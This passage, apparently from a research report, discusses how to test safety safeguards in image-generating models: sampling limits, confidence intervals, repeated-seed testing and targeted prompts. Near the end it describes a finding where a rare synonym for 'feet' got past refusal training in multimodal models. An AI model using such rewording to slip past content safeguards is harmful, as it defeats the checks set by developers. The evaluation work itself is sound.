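A test with one picture per prompt estimates the average rate of unwanted pictures across the prompts in the set. Even when that average is low, some prompts could produce an unwanted picture every time. A bound on what the model can produce would also have to cover prompts that nobody has tried.

Generating one picture per prompt gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, even for the prompts in the set. With two failures in 79, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average failure rate runs from about 0.7 to 8.8 percent. If a prompt has a 2.5 percent chance of failing each time, someone who tries it 20 times has a 40 percent chance of getting the unwanted picture at least once.

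*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested each of 100 prompts with 20 different starting noises and had people check the resulting 2,000 pictures for each method. Repeating each prompt gives a better estimate for those 100 prompts, but not for others.

The prompts also need to target the safeguard under test. Prompts that produce the unwanted concept in an unrestricted model, or get past an older safeguard, may miss the weak points of a new one, which an attacker with access to the new system can search for directly.

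*Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes a weakness that a developer would be unlikely to find. Models that generate both text and pictures were trained to refuse requests for pictures of feet. They refused most prompts containing the word "feet" and accepted all the harmless ones, so they would have passed an ordinary test. But when a prompt used "secondary balance units", a rare expression for feet that a developer would have to know to include in a test, only one of the models ever refused.
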